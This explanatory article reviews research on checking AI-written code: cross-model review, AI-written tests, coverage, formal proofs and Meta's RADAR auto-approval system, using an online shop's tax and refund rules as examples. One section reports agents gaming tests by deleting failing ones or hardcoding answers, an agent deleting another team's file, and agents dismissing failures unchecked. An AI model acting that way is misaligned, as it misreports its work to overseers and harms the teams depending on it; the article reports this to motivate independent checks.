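With code, researchers can measure the bias by running tests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared the number of functions each judge called correct with the number that passed their tests, separately for each code author. If a judge approves 60 of one model's functions and only 50 pass, it overrates that model's code. A difference of zero doesn't mean the judge is accurate, because it may have approved ten bad functions and rejected ten good ones.

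According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Crupi and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges also underestimate the correctness of human-written Java and Python code. In a team where people and agents both submit changes, that would mean more false alarms about the people's code.

A verdict on a whole function is less specific than a code review, where the reviewer has to say what is wrong and where. Researchers also can't tell which faults a judge misses just from knowing that it is biased. They have to give the same faulty code to the model that wrote it and to a different model for review.

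### What happens when a different model reviews the code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code, and it had to return a finished program, either the original or a corrected version. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the returned program.

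| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failing drafts, so a model can find some of its own faults. Part of this may be luck, because a fresh attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds where the last one failed, and the experiment had no condition in which the author simply tried again. One of Opus 4.7's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the code.

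If models are blind to their own faults, each should be worse at fixing its own drafts, relative to the other model, than at fixing the other's. Opus 4.7 fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failing drafts, 15 percentage points more than the 64% GPT-5.5 fixed itself. On Opus 4.7's own failing drafts, it had no lead. That fits a blind spot, but there were only ten of those drafts. If Opus 4.7 had fixed one more, it would have led by 10 points there, and most of the difference between the two leads would have disappeared.

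The clearer result is that a poorly chosen reviewer can do harm. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Opus 4.7's working programs, in one case by replacing a sound method with a new one that failed. In an ordinary pull request, the reviewer would comment and the author could refuse, so some of these changes would be false alarms rather than broken programs. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Opus 4.7 review GPT-5.5's code and not the other way around. Both models have since been replaced, so that advice is out of date, but a team can't assume that a different model will review code better than the model that wrote it.

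*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examined whether reviewers miss the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song compared reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models with reviews by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the material.

In the main comparison, Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 errors, so replacing one of them with a GPT-5.4 review raised the total by 21.

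The mixed pair may have found more errors than the two Opus 4.6 reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because the models differ. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Opus 4.6 reviews together. A better test of mixing models is to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, which Song could do for 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82 of them and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. On the code alone, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors than Opus 4.6 (40% against 37%), but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error (36% against 47%).

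Song's data also have serious weaknesses. An AI agent transcribed the Opus 4.6 reviews, and the original output no longer exists. The three Opus 4.6 runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the highest. A program matched findings to planted errors by comparing keywords and line numbers, and nobody checked the results by hand. It may have undercounted Opus 4.6's findings, because most of that run's reviews were in English while the list of errors was in Korean.

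The design is also limited because Opus 4.6 planted the errors on purpose rather than making them out of ignorance. A model can deliberately change a correct tax rule to a wrong one and still recognize the wrong rule later. Planted errors largely fail to test the important case, in which the model wrote a fault while everything it had learned suggested the code was right.

A better experiment would collect faults that several models had made by accident, confirm each one, and have every model review all of them. Researchers could then test whether a model does worse on its own faults than its general skill and the difficulty of the faults would predict. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call for a similar benchmark with planted faults, comparing reviewers that run on the same model, a related model and an independent one. Until someone runs such experiments on a large scale, the evidence that models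 miss the same faults in code review will remain weaker than the evidence that they make the same mistakes when writing code and answering questions.

### Why a second look can still work

Checking its own code can be easier for an agent than writing it. An agent writing the online shop's tax function has to get every case right, but a reviewer can reject the function after finding one case that goes wrong, such as the three items at $1.05 whose tax comes out a cent short. A reviewer can also concentrate on one question, while the author has to handle the calculation, the layout of the code and the tests at once.

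*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes a 2026 benchmark by Mahmud in which twelve models reviewed pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one faulty. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. They also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, so some of them caught most faults partly by rejecting many designs, whether correct or faulty. The models were not reviewing code they had written.

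Knight and Leveson's examples suggest which faults a second look is likely to catch. One student typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, and another forgot to set a result on one path through a function. Both students knew how to write the code correctly and could have found their slips by rereading it. Comparing cosines was a misunderstanding, and the students who did it would probably have approved it in someone else's program.

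A model can make both kinds of mistake. If the shop's agent correctly plans to apply tax to the total but types the wrong variable, a second run of the same model has a good chance of catching the error. If the model treats rounding tax per item as standard for shops, a second run will probably accept the code for the same reason the first run wrote it.

The same model can also report more of the mistakes when given different instructions, as happened when Sun and colleagues asked their AI reviewer of Go code for every problem instead of only the most important one.

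How much self-review adds also depends on how carefully the author worked. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts because it had already checked them. Opus 4.7 took 86 seconds per problem, while GPT-5.5 took 39 and left more easy-to-find faults. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the theory, since an author that removes its easy faults leaves the hard ones for the reviewer.

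A more accurate reviewer can also catch more faults than a more independent one. Two reviewers who both miss the same 10% of faults let 10% through, while two fully independent reviewers who each miss 40% let 16% through. A team that picks a weaker model only because it comes from another company may therefore end up with more faults. It may also get unusual false alarms. In Song's study, the reviewing models sometimes wrongly reported that a tool or feature did not exist, apparently because they hadn't learned about it.

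### The model, the context and the requirement

An author and a reviewer can share three things that lead them to miss the same fault. The tax example shows why each needs a different remedy.

| What they share | How the tax fault gets through | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It has learned to expect rounding per item | A model that has learned something different |
| The context | The author's notes say the rounding rule is correct, and the reviewer believes them | A fresh session without the notes |
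| The requirement | The ticket doesn't say whether to round each item or the total | Someone who knows the shop's rule |

A shared context is the easiest of these to remove. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a reviewer at the company GA technologies that runs inside the developer's own coding agent. Kleene starts three types of reviewing agent, none of which receives the earlier conversation. One type sees only the source code, another consults outside sources, and the third applies the project's written rules. They may all run on the same model that wrote the code, but they cannot simply accept the reasons it gave for its choices.

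The benefit of a fresh session is less clear. In Song's data, reviews in a fresh session were only slightly better than reviews in the conversation that produced the work, and the difference could be chance. A second review in that conversation was significantly worse than one in a fresh session. Changing the context also seemed to have little effect on which errors Opus 4.6 found. Its findings in the two contexts overlapped by 60%, about as much as those of two reviews under the same conditions. Its overlap with GPT-5.4 was 46%, which suggests that changing the model changed the findings more.

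The comparison is not a clean test of context, because the fresh reviewer did not see the original request either. Code reviewers often need that request, because with only the code they can notice that it crashes but not that it solves the wrong problem. Giving the reviewer the request but not the author's explanation would remove one source of shared error, and the reviewer would still know what the change is for.

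A reviewer that keeps the ticket can be misled by any mistake in it. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, agents from different companies worked from the same specification and failed together on parts of it that were hard or ambiguous. A clear specification would not have prevented all of the shared failures, since Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected theirs beforehand and the students still shared misunderstandings about geometry. But where the specification is unclear, the reviewing model has no better information than the model that wrote the code.

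All of this concerns unintentional mistakes. If a model deliberately hid a fault, a reviewer running on the same model might not report it even if it noticed it.

In the shop's case, an agent might read "round sales tax to the nearest cent", round the tax on each item, and write tests that expect 24 cents of tax for three items at $1.05. A reviewer using a different model in a fresh session could read the ticket the same way, conclude that the code matches it, and see every test pass. The reviewer would see the fault only if the expected answer of 25 cents came from another source, such as the shop's accountant or its written tax policy.

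## What can check code without relying on a model's opinion?

Compilers, tests and proofs apply fixed rules, so they give the same result whichever model wrote the code. But somebody has to decide what counts as correct. If the code's author decides, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the check.

### A refund window that starts on the wrong day

Suppose the online shop accepts refund requests up to 14 days after the order. A new ticket says "Allow refunds within 30 days of delivery." The agent changes 14 to 30 but keeps counting from the order date. It then writes two tests, and both pass. One checks that the shop accepts a request 20 days after the order, and the other checks that it refuses a request after 35 days.

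A customer orders on March 1, receives the parcel on March 8 and asks for a refund on April 5. Under the ticket, the customer should get a refund because only 28 days have passed since delivery, but the code rejects the request because 35 days have passed since the order.

Suppose the description, code, and tests in a change all use a 30-day refund window, but this doesn't match the ticket. The change is consistent with itself, so a reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the change with the ticket.

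### What each check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it cannot see | Who supplies the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | The parts fit together | Whether the program does the right thing | The language's designers and whoever declares the types |
| Static analysis | The code breaks none of the tool's rules | Rules specific to the business | The tool's makers, or a team that adds its own rules |
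| Existing tests | The behavior they cover still works | New behavior | Earlier programmers |
| Random tests of a stated property | The property held in every case tried | Anything the property leaves out | Whoever states the property |
| Comparison with an older version | Which results changed on the inputs tried | Whether a change is right | The older program |
| Formal proof | The code meets its specification for every input covered | Whether the specification is right | Whoever writes the specification |
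| Gradual release with monitoring | The measured numbers stayed normal for the first users | Slow or unmeasured harm | Whoever chooses the numbers |

The agent's refund code compiles because the order date and the delivery date have the same type. A team could give them different types and let the refund function accept only a delivery date. The compiler would then reject the agent's version, but only because someone had written the ticket's rule into the types.

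Compilers do catch many other mistakes by agents. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. In 18% of the stages that failed the tests of new behavior, the tests did not compile with the agent's code, usually because its names or data types did not match the agreed ones. About three quarters of the missing names were in specifications the agent had already received.

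A static analyser might warn that the refund function crashes when a parcel has no delivery date, but not that the refund window starts on the wrong day.

The shop's existing tests might check that it accepts a request after 10 days and refuses one after 60, and both tests would still pass. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) measured how reliable such passes are, using an agent with a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent ran the most relevant test file and it passed, 28% of the patches still failed the hidden tests. When it ran other tests from the repository and they passed, 40% of the patches failed.

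Random testing can find the refund fault quickly if the property comes from the ticket. A programmer states that the shop must accept every request made up to 30 days after delivery, and a program generates cases and looks for one that breaks the rule. If delivery takes a week and each request falls on a random day in the 60 days after the order, the code gives the wrong answer on 7 of those 60 days. The chance that 100 random cases all miss the fault is

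(53/60)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. But if the agent states the property and counts from the order, a million random cases will pass.

Comparing the new code with the old doesn't directly show the fault here, because both versions refuse the April 5 request, which should now be accepted. The two versions differ only on requests made 15 to 30 days after the order, which the shop used to refuse and now accepts. That looks right for a ticket that asked for a more generous rule. A reviewer could notice the missing change by using the ticket to list the expected differences before looking at the actual ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing a patch with a known fix. The comparison exposes faults that ordinary tests miss, but someone still has to judge each difference against the stated requirements.

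Finally, the shop could turn on the new rule for 5% of customers and monitor the results. Monitoring would quickly reveal crashes or a slow checkout page. Here it would show more approved refunds, as everyone expected, and the wrongful refusals would look like ordinary ones. The shop would probably discover the fault when a customer who had read the refund policy complained. It would then learn the requirement that its earlier checks lacked, after it had already refused that customer a refund.

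### When AI-written tests confirm the fault

The agent's second test makes a request 35 days after the order, which can expose the fault if the parcel took a week to arrive. But the test wrongly expects a refusal, so it passes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) calls this triggering a fault without detecting it. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the program give a wrong result, and detects the fault only if it also expects a different result.

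Researchers had five models write programs for four sets of coding tasks and collected 73,785 faulty programs. Almost any test would expose 59% of these. From the rest, they kept the hardest fault for each task, about 6,000, and ran AI-written tests on them. The tests' inputs triggered between 32% and 39% of these faults on average, depending on how they selected the tests, but the tests detected only 1% to 2%. The tests therefore failed mostly because of their expected results, not their inputs.

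A likely reason is that models treat the code they are shown as a description of what it should do. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) tested this with 318 functions from real Java projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version. Eleven models, some both with and without extended reasoning, wrote tests after reading one version, and the researchers ran every test on both. A test that passes on the buggy version and fails on the corrected one confirms the bug as correct behavior, while one with the opposite results exposes it.

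When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests confirmed the bug and 2.98% exposed it. With the corrected code, those figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. Most of the other tests didn't exercise the buggy behavior. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from correct code also wrote the most bug-confirming tests from buggy code, so a more capable model may not solve the problem.

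Zhao and colleagues then varied what the models could read. In the table, "description" means a short summary of the method's purpose that a model wrote from the buggy code.

| What the model read | Tests confirming the bug | Tests exposing the bug | Methods with an exposed bug, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
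| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |

Adding a description helped little while the buggy code was still there, but removing the code helped much more. Models given neither the code nor a description, only the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding class, exposed bugs in more methods than models given the buggy code.

In Hamidi and colleagues' study, which used models from 2025, hiding the code and giving the model the task description improved bug detection by only about 6.6% on average. A description derived from buggy code can inherit the bug. A ticket written by a person should be a better starting point, as long as the model reads it correctly.

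*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) is much more favorable to AI. Its AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests caught 17%. But the study compares general-purpose human tests with AI tests written at the time of a bug fix, when the correct behavior is already known. It is good evidence for using AI to stop an old bug from returning, and weaker evidence on whether an agent can test its own new code.

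Wang and colleagues' study is closer to the refund case because its agents wrote both the code and the tests from a specification. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. The code passed the hidden tests of the new behavior in 52.7% of those stages and in 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the code was right.

Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which an agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but still failed the hidden tests. In all 60, the agent could have worked out the correct result from the material it had. A specification stated that result explicitly in 34 stages, and in the other 26 it followed from the specifications or from the code the agent had started with.

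### Why more coverage doesn't help

Teams often set a minimum for how much of the code their tests must cover. Statement coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they try, such as accepting and refusing a refund. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) describes developers who require coverage above 70% before a merge. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that a team at Google made AI-generated test coverage mandatory.

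The agent's two refund tests reach 100% on both measures, because one leads to an acceptance and the other to a refusal. Coverage shows which code the tests ran, regardless of the results they expected. The tests in Hamidi and colleagues' study had also been selected to score as high as possible, but they detected almost none of the hard faults.

Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as turning "<" into ">", and checks whether any test fails. If none does, either the tests are too weak to detect the change or the altered code behaves exactly like the original. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends mutation testing especially when one agent writes both the code and the tests, and suggests having an agent choose where to make the changes.

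Deliberately breaking code and rerunning its tests exposes empty tests. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the researchers replaced an entire mail-handling function with a line that returned zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed, because it tested a situation in which the function was supposed to do nothing and return zero.

Mutation testing would also make the refund tests more thorough, but they would still check the wrong rule. If a tool changed the limit from 30 days to 31, both tests would still pass, so the agent might add a test for a request made exactly 31 days after the order. The tests would then enforce the mistaken deadline to the day.

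### Would maintainers merge what passes?

Even good tests cover only part of what a project needs from a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with maintainers' reviews for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent tries to resolve an issue, and the benchmark scores the result by running tests from the project. METR, which evaluates AI models' abilities, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

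The maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistent human judgment. To make that allowance, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

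Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for not following the project's standards, which tests rarely measure. They rejected others for breaking other parts of the program or not fixing the issue, problems that better tests might have caught.

Test failures were much more reliable than passes. METR had maintainers review some AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. People had already screened these tests to remove unfair ones, so a typical project's tests may reject good changes more often.

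METR does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human author can revise a change after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models probably do better. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The study does show that a benchmark can count an issue as resolved when a maintainer would not.

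### Why authors should not control the tests that judge them

An agent that misunderstands the task can write a test that repeats the misunderstanding. An agent can also cheat, for example by deleting a failing test or writing code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the automated check without doing the task.

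Agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a benchmark of cheating on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the benchmark.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
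| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These percentages are averages over 25 scenarios, with wide margins of error. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top means little. The scenarios also cover more than tests. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely an agent is to tamper with a team's tests, but the gap between 1% and 60% is large enough to matter when choosing an agent.

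An agent's instructions and what it sees other agents do can also affect whether it cheats on tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Many teams give their agents a similar instruction. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A rejected pull request that other agents can read may therefore spread the cheat it contains.

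Code authors also decide how to interpret a failing test. In Wang and colleagues' study, 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before, but it checked this in only 23 of those by running the same test on the earlier code. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. An automated check can settle the question by running each failing test on the code from before the change.

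To avoid these problems, the tests that decide whether a change is acceptable should come from someone other than its author, and the author should not be able to edit them. The author can still write as many tests as it likes for its own use. Keeping some of the deciding tests hidden also prevents code that works only on the tested inputs. If the shop's customer-service manager supplies the April 5 case and the expected answer, the agent can no longer make the same mistake in both the code and the test.

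Hidden tests can be unfair, though. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests in a pull request may be too strict, because a programmer wrote them to validate one particular change and not every correct solution. A hidden refund test should check whether the customer gets the money, not fail over a function name that the ticket never specified.

### What a formal proof adds

Tests run the code on some inputs, while a formal proof covers every input the specification describes. Someone first writes the specification as a mathematical statement. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code satisfies it, and a program checks each step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a model can write it without anyone relying on the model's opinion.

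There are two main ways to prove that code meets its specification. In Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the programmer writes out the proof. In Dafny or Verus, the programmer adds the specification and some supporting facts to the code, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains.

For the refund rule, let o be the day of the order, d the day of delivery and r the day of the request. A correct specification is

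for all o ≤ d ≤ r: the shop accepts the request exactly when r − d ≤ 30

The agent's code accepts when r − o ≤ 30. It can't be proved correct, because o = 0, d = 7 and r = 35 is a counterexample. The shop should accept because r − d is 28, but the code refuses because r − o is 35.

A specification can also be true but incomplete. Suppose it requires only that the shop never accept a request more than 30 days after delivery. The agent's faulty code satisfies this, because a request within 30 days of the order is also within 30 days of the later delivery. The code could therefore be proved to meet the specification and still deny the customer the refund.

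Until recently, the work of writing proofs kept the method rare. *RAIN* (2026) lists landmarks including CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) still named handwritten proofs as the main obstacle to verified software. It proposed having Claude Code, which has no special training in the subject, write whole proofs.

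Results from the following months suggest that this obstacle is shrinking fast:

- In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a public benchmark of program verification. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was where leading models got stuck.
- *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost for cryptographic code at a few dollars per line. Its seven hardest test proofs would each have taken a person hours.
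- RAIN, an agent specialized in Rocq proofs, completed over 90% of the proofs from a project published after its model's release, at a much lower cost than general coding agents.
- *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reduced the cost of Lean proofs by up to 30.9%, compared with the strongest earlier method on problems that both could solve.

At three dollars per line, proving a ten-line refund function correct would cost about $30, not much more than one of Anthropic's multi-agent reviews. A program of 100,000 lines would cost $300,000, and the team would have to redo part of the work whenever the code changed. These figures are rough, since cryptographic code is unusually demanding but also unusually well specified.

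That last point matters most for ordinary software. The benchmark supplied its specifications, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how well the results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. Cryptographic standards define exactly what a program should compute, but a shop's refund policy may exist only as a sentence in a ticket and in a manager's memory. An agent that misreads the sentence can write the wrong specification and then correctly prove, with little effort, that its code meets that specification.

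Code that has been formally verified can still need testing. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) ran randomly generated programs through two verified compilers that agents had written, and found defects. Repair agents fixed all of them, and the study found no evidence of cheating.

### What to give an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer that reads only a diff and the author's tests can easily share the author's misunderstanding. Osmani wants every pull request to include evidence that it works, such as test results, logs or screenshots. This helps, but a screenshot of the shop accepting a refund on day 20 doesn't show what happens during the disputed week. The reviewer needs evidence from checks based on the requirement itself.

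For a business rule, the most useful combination for the effort is probably the original ticket, a few worked cases from the person responsible for the policy, and random tests of a property taken from the ticket. The reviewer can then run the code on the April 5 case and report a definite failure. It can also look for parts of the ticket that no case covers, such as what happens to an order that arrives in two parcels.

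If a change is only supposed to reorganize the code, the reviewer can judge it mostly against the old version by running both and investigating any difference in results. If the change is supposed to alter behavior, the reviewer also needs the ticket to work out which differences should appear and whether any are missing.

Proof makes most sense for small pieces of code where a fault would do serious damage and the correct behavior is easy to state exactly, as in encryption. A person who knows the requirement should read the specification, and an AI reviewer can help by looking for faulty programs that would still satisfy it. Random tests can check the parts outside the proof.

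Compilers, static analysers and existing tests are practical to run on every change, but they don't replace checking that the change does what the ticket asks. Boonstra's team uses approvals that take effect once the tests pass, to avoid waiting for colleagues in other time zones, but these don't replace that check either. If the agent wrote those tests, it has largely set the condition for its own approval.

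Sometimes nobody has written the requirement down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches by agents that pass every test but break a rule that only an expert in the business would recognize. It recommends storing the expert's objection in the repository as a test, along with the reason. The shop could record that a customer who orders on March 1 and receives the parcel on March 8 can still get a refund on April 5, because customers shouldn't lose days to slow delivery. If the team only discusses the case in a meeting, the next agent can make the same mistake and pass every check.

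## When can a change go in without a person reading it?

Most of the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no review on record. Some companies now deliberately skip human review for changes they have decided don't need it. Anthropic's Claude Code team, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, calls "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. By that standard, a person may need to read a new refund rule carefully but not a corrected code comment. Meta has built a system that tries to tell such changes apart automatically.

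### How Meta's RADAR decides

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain why the company wanted this automation. In one year, the average number of significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If both averages cover the same changes, each developer's monthly output roughly tripled. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

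Meta's RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, merges some changes without a human reviewer and sends the rest to people. It first sorts changes by who or what made them. Some come from fixed-rule scripts, such as one that renames a function everywhere it appears. Meta checks such a script once and then accepts all its changes. A script that uses a language model can produce something different each time, so RADAR examines each change it makes.

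Many other changes come from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which follows "runbooks", prepared sets of instructions for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A runbook's changes can skip human review only if, over the past 60 days, it has had no production incidents (serious faults in the live service), few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge it by. Two runbooks can therefore make identical changes, and one may still need review because it has a history of reverts. Meta permanently excludes some runbooks that have caused incidents, along with any that have "test" in their name, so that agents don't alter tests unsupervised.

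RADAR then leaves to people any open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the US law on companies' financial reporting), and anything that needs additional reviews. For changes by people, it also excludes drafts, previously rejected changes and certain files. The author must have an eligible role and a link to an on-call rotation, in which engineers take turns responding to faults. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

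Next comes the risk score. A machine-learning model predicts how likely a change is to do harm, mainly by causing a production incident. RADAR lets through only changes below a certain percentile, which depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | AI review of each change | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed-rule script | None | No | None |
| Trusted RACER runbook | Safest 50% | Yes | None |
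| Other runbooks and AI bots | Safest 20% | Yes | None |
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes | After the merge, or none if it passes stricter tests |

Agents get looser limits than people. Adams and colleagues say only that the two differ in risk and volume, but a likely reason is that a trusted runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while a person's next change could be of any kind.

An AI reviewer then reads the code and looks for signs that the change is safe or risky. Signs of safety include deleted dead code, formatting, documentation, added tests and added logging (code that records what a program does). Signs of risk include logic errors, security holes, slow code, big structural changes and anything that would take a lot of effort to review. The reviewer approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a safe category. Any sign of risk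 sends the change to a person. Fixed-rule checks, such as the project's tests, also have to pass.

Even then, RADAR limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, so a faulty one can't flood the program. Changes by agents wait for a set time before they merge, during which a person can reject them. A person whose change passes can merge it at once, with a colleague reading it later, or wait for an ordinary review.

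At the online shop, a system like this might let an agent delete a tax function that nothing uses. It should send the new rounding rule to a person, because RADAR's AI reviewer also checks for business logic that needs human judgment. But much depends on local settings. One organization at Meta has set the risk threshold for bots so loosely that the score has little effect and the decision depends mainly on the AI reviewer. If that reviewer misses the same kinds of mistakes as the coding agent, the risk score won't make up for it.

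### Does RADAR make changes safer, or pick safe ones?

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, reaching 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this kind of automation can ease the review bottleneck without compromising safety.

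However, RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so their rate would be low even if its review added nothing. The paper's own example shows how large this effect can be. It describes a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100,000 changes cause 100 incidents, one each:

| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
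| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

The incident rate among the unflagged changes is already 13.5 times lower, before anyone has reviewed anything.

RADAR usually excludes far more than the riskiest tenth of changes. Its threshold for trusted runbooks excludes the riskier half. If the safer half caused 2% of the incidents and the riskier half caused 98%, the rates would differ by a factor of 49. Adams and colleagues don't report the real split, so selection could explain the whole fiftyfold gap. The AI reviewer adds to the selection by favoring changes such as new documentation, which will rarely take down a service regardless of who reviews them. Selection would also explain why the gap is so much smaller for reverts, since the score mainly predicts incidents.

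The low rate is still good news for Meta, because few of the changes it merges this way seem to cause incidents. But the comparison doesn't show how many of those incidents a human reviewer would have prevented. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and seem to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is unclear. That supports using RADAR, but the experts were guessing about reviews that never took place.

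The rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, though it merged only 62% of them, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident. If the other 203,570 never merged, and the comparison group includes only merged changes, then counting only merged changes would raise RADAR's rates by 61%. Its incident rate would be about 1/31 of the comparison rate instead of 1/50, and its revert rate would be just over half instead of a third. But if people later merged many of the changes that RADAR did not merge, those may have been the riskier ones, and RADAR's own merges could have a better record than the paper reports.

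Meta also relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say safety didn't suffer. They give incident and revert rates only for all 535,290 changes combined, so the average could hide a rise after the switch. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but not what share it approved before.

The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would leave no time at all. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes it to mean 3.3 times as fast, or a cut of about 70%. If it means that other changes took 330% longer, the cut is about 77%. The time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. All these figures compare selected simple changes with ordinary ones, which take longer anyway.

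Other organizations are adopting similar systems. An AI reviewer can now approve maintainers' pull requests in PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Under RADAR, by contrast, people review open-source code. At the language-learning company Duolingo, a bot rates the risk of each pull request. Deitke (2026), in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, reports that the time to merge fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects.

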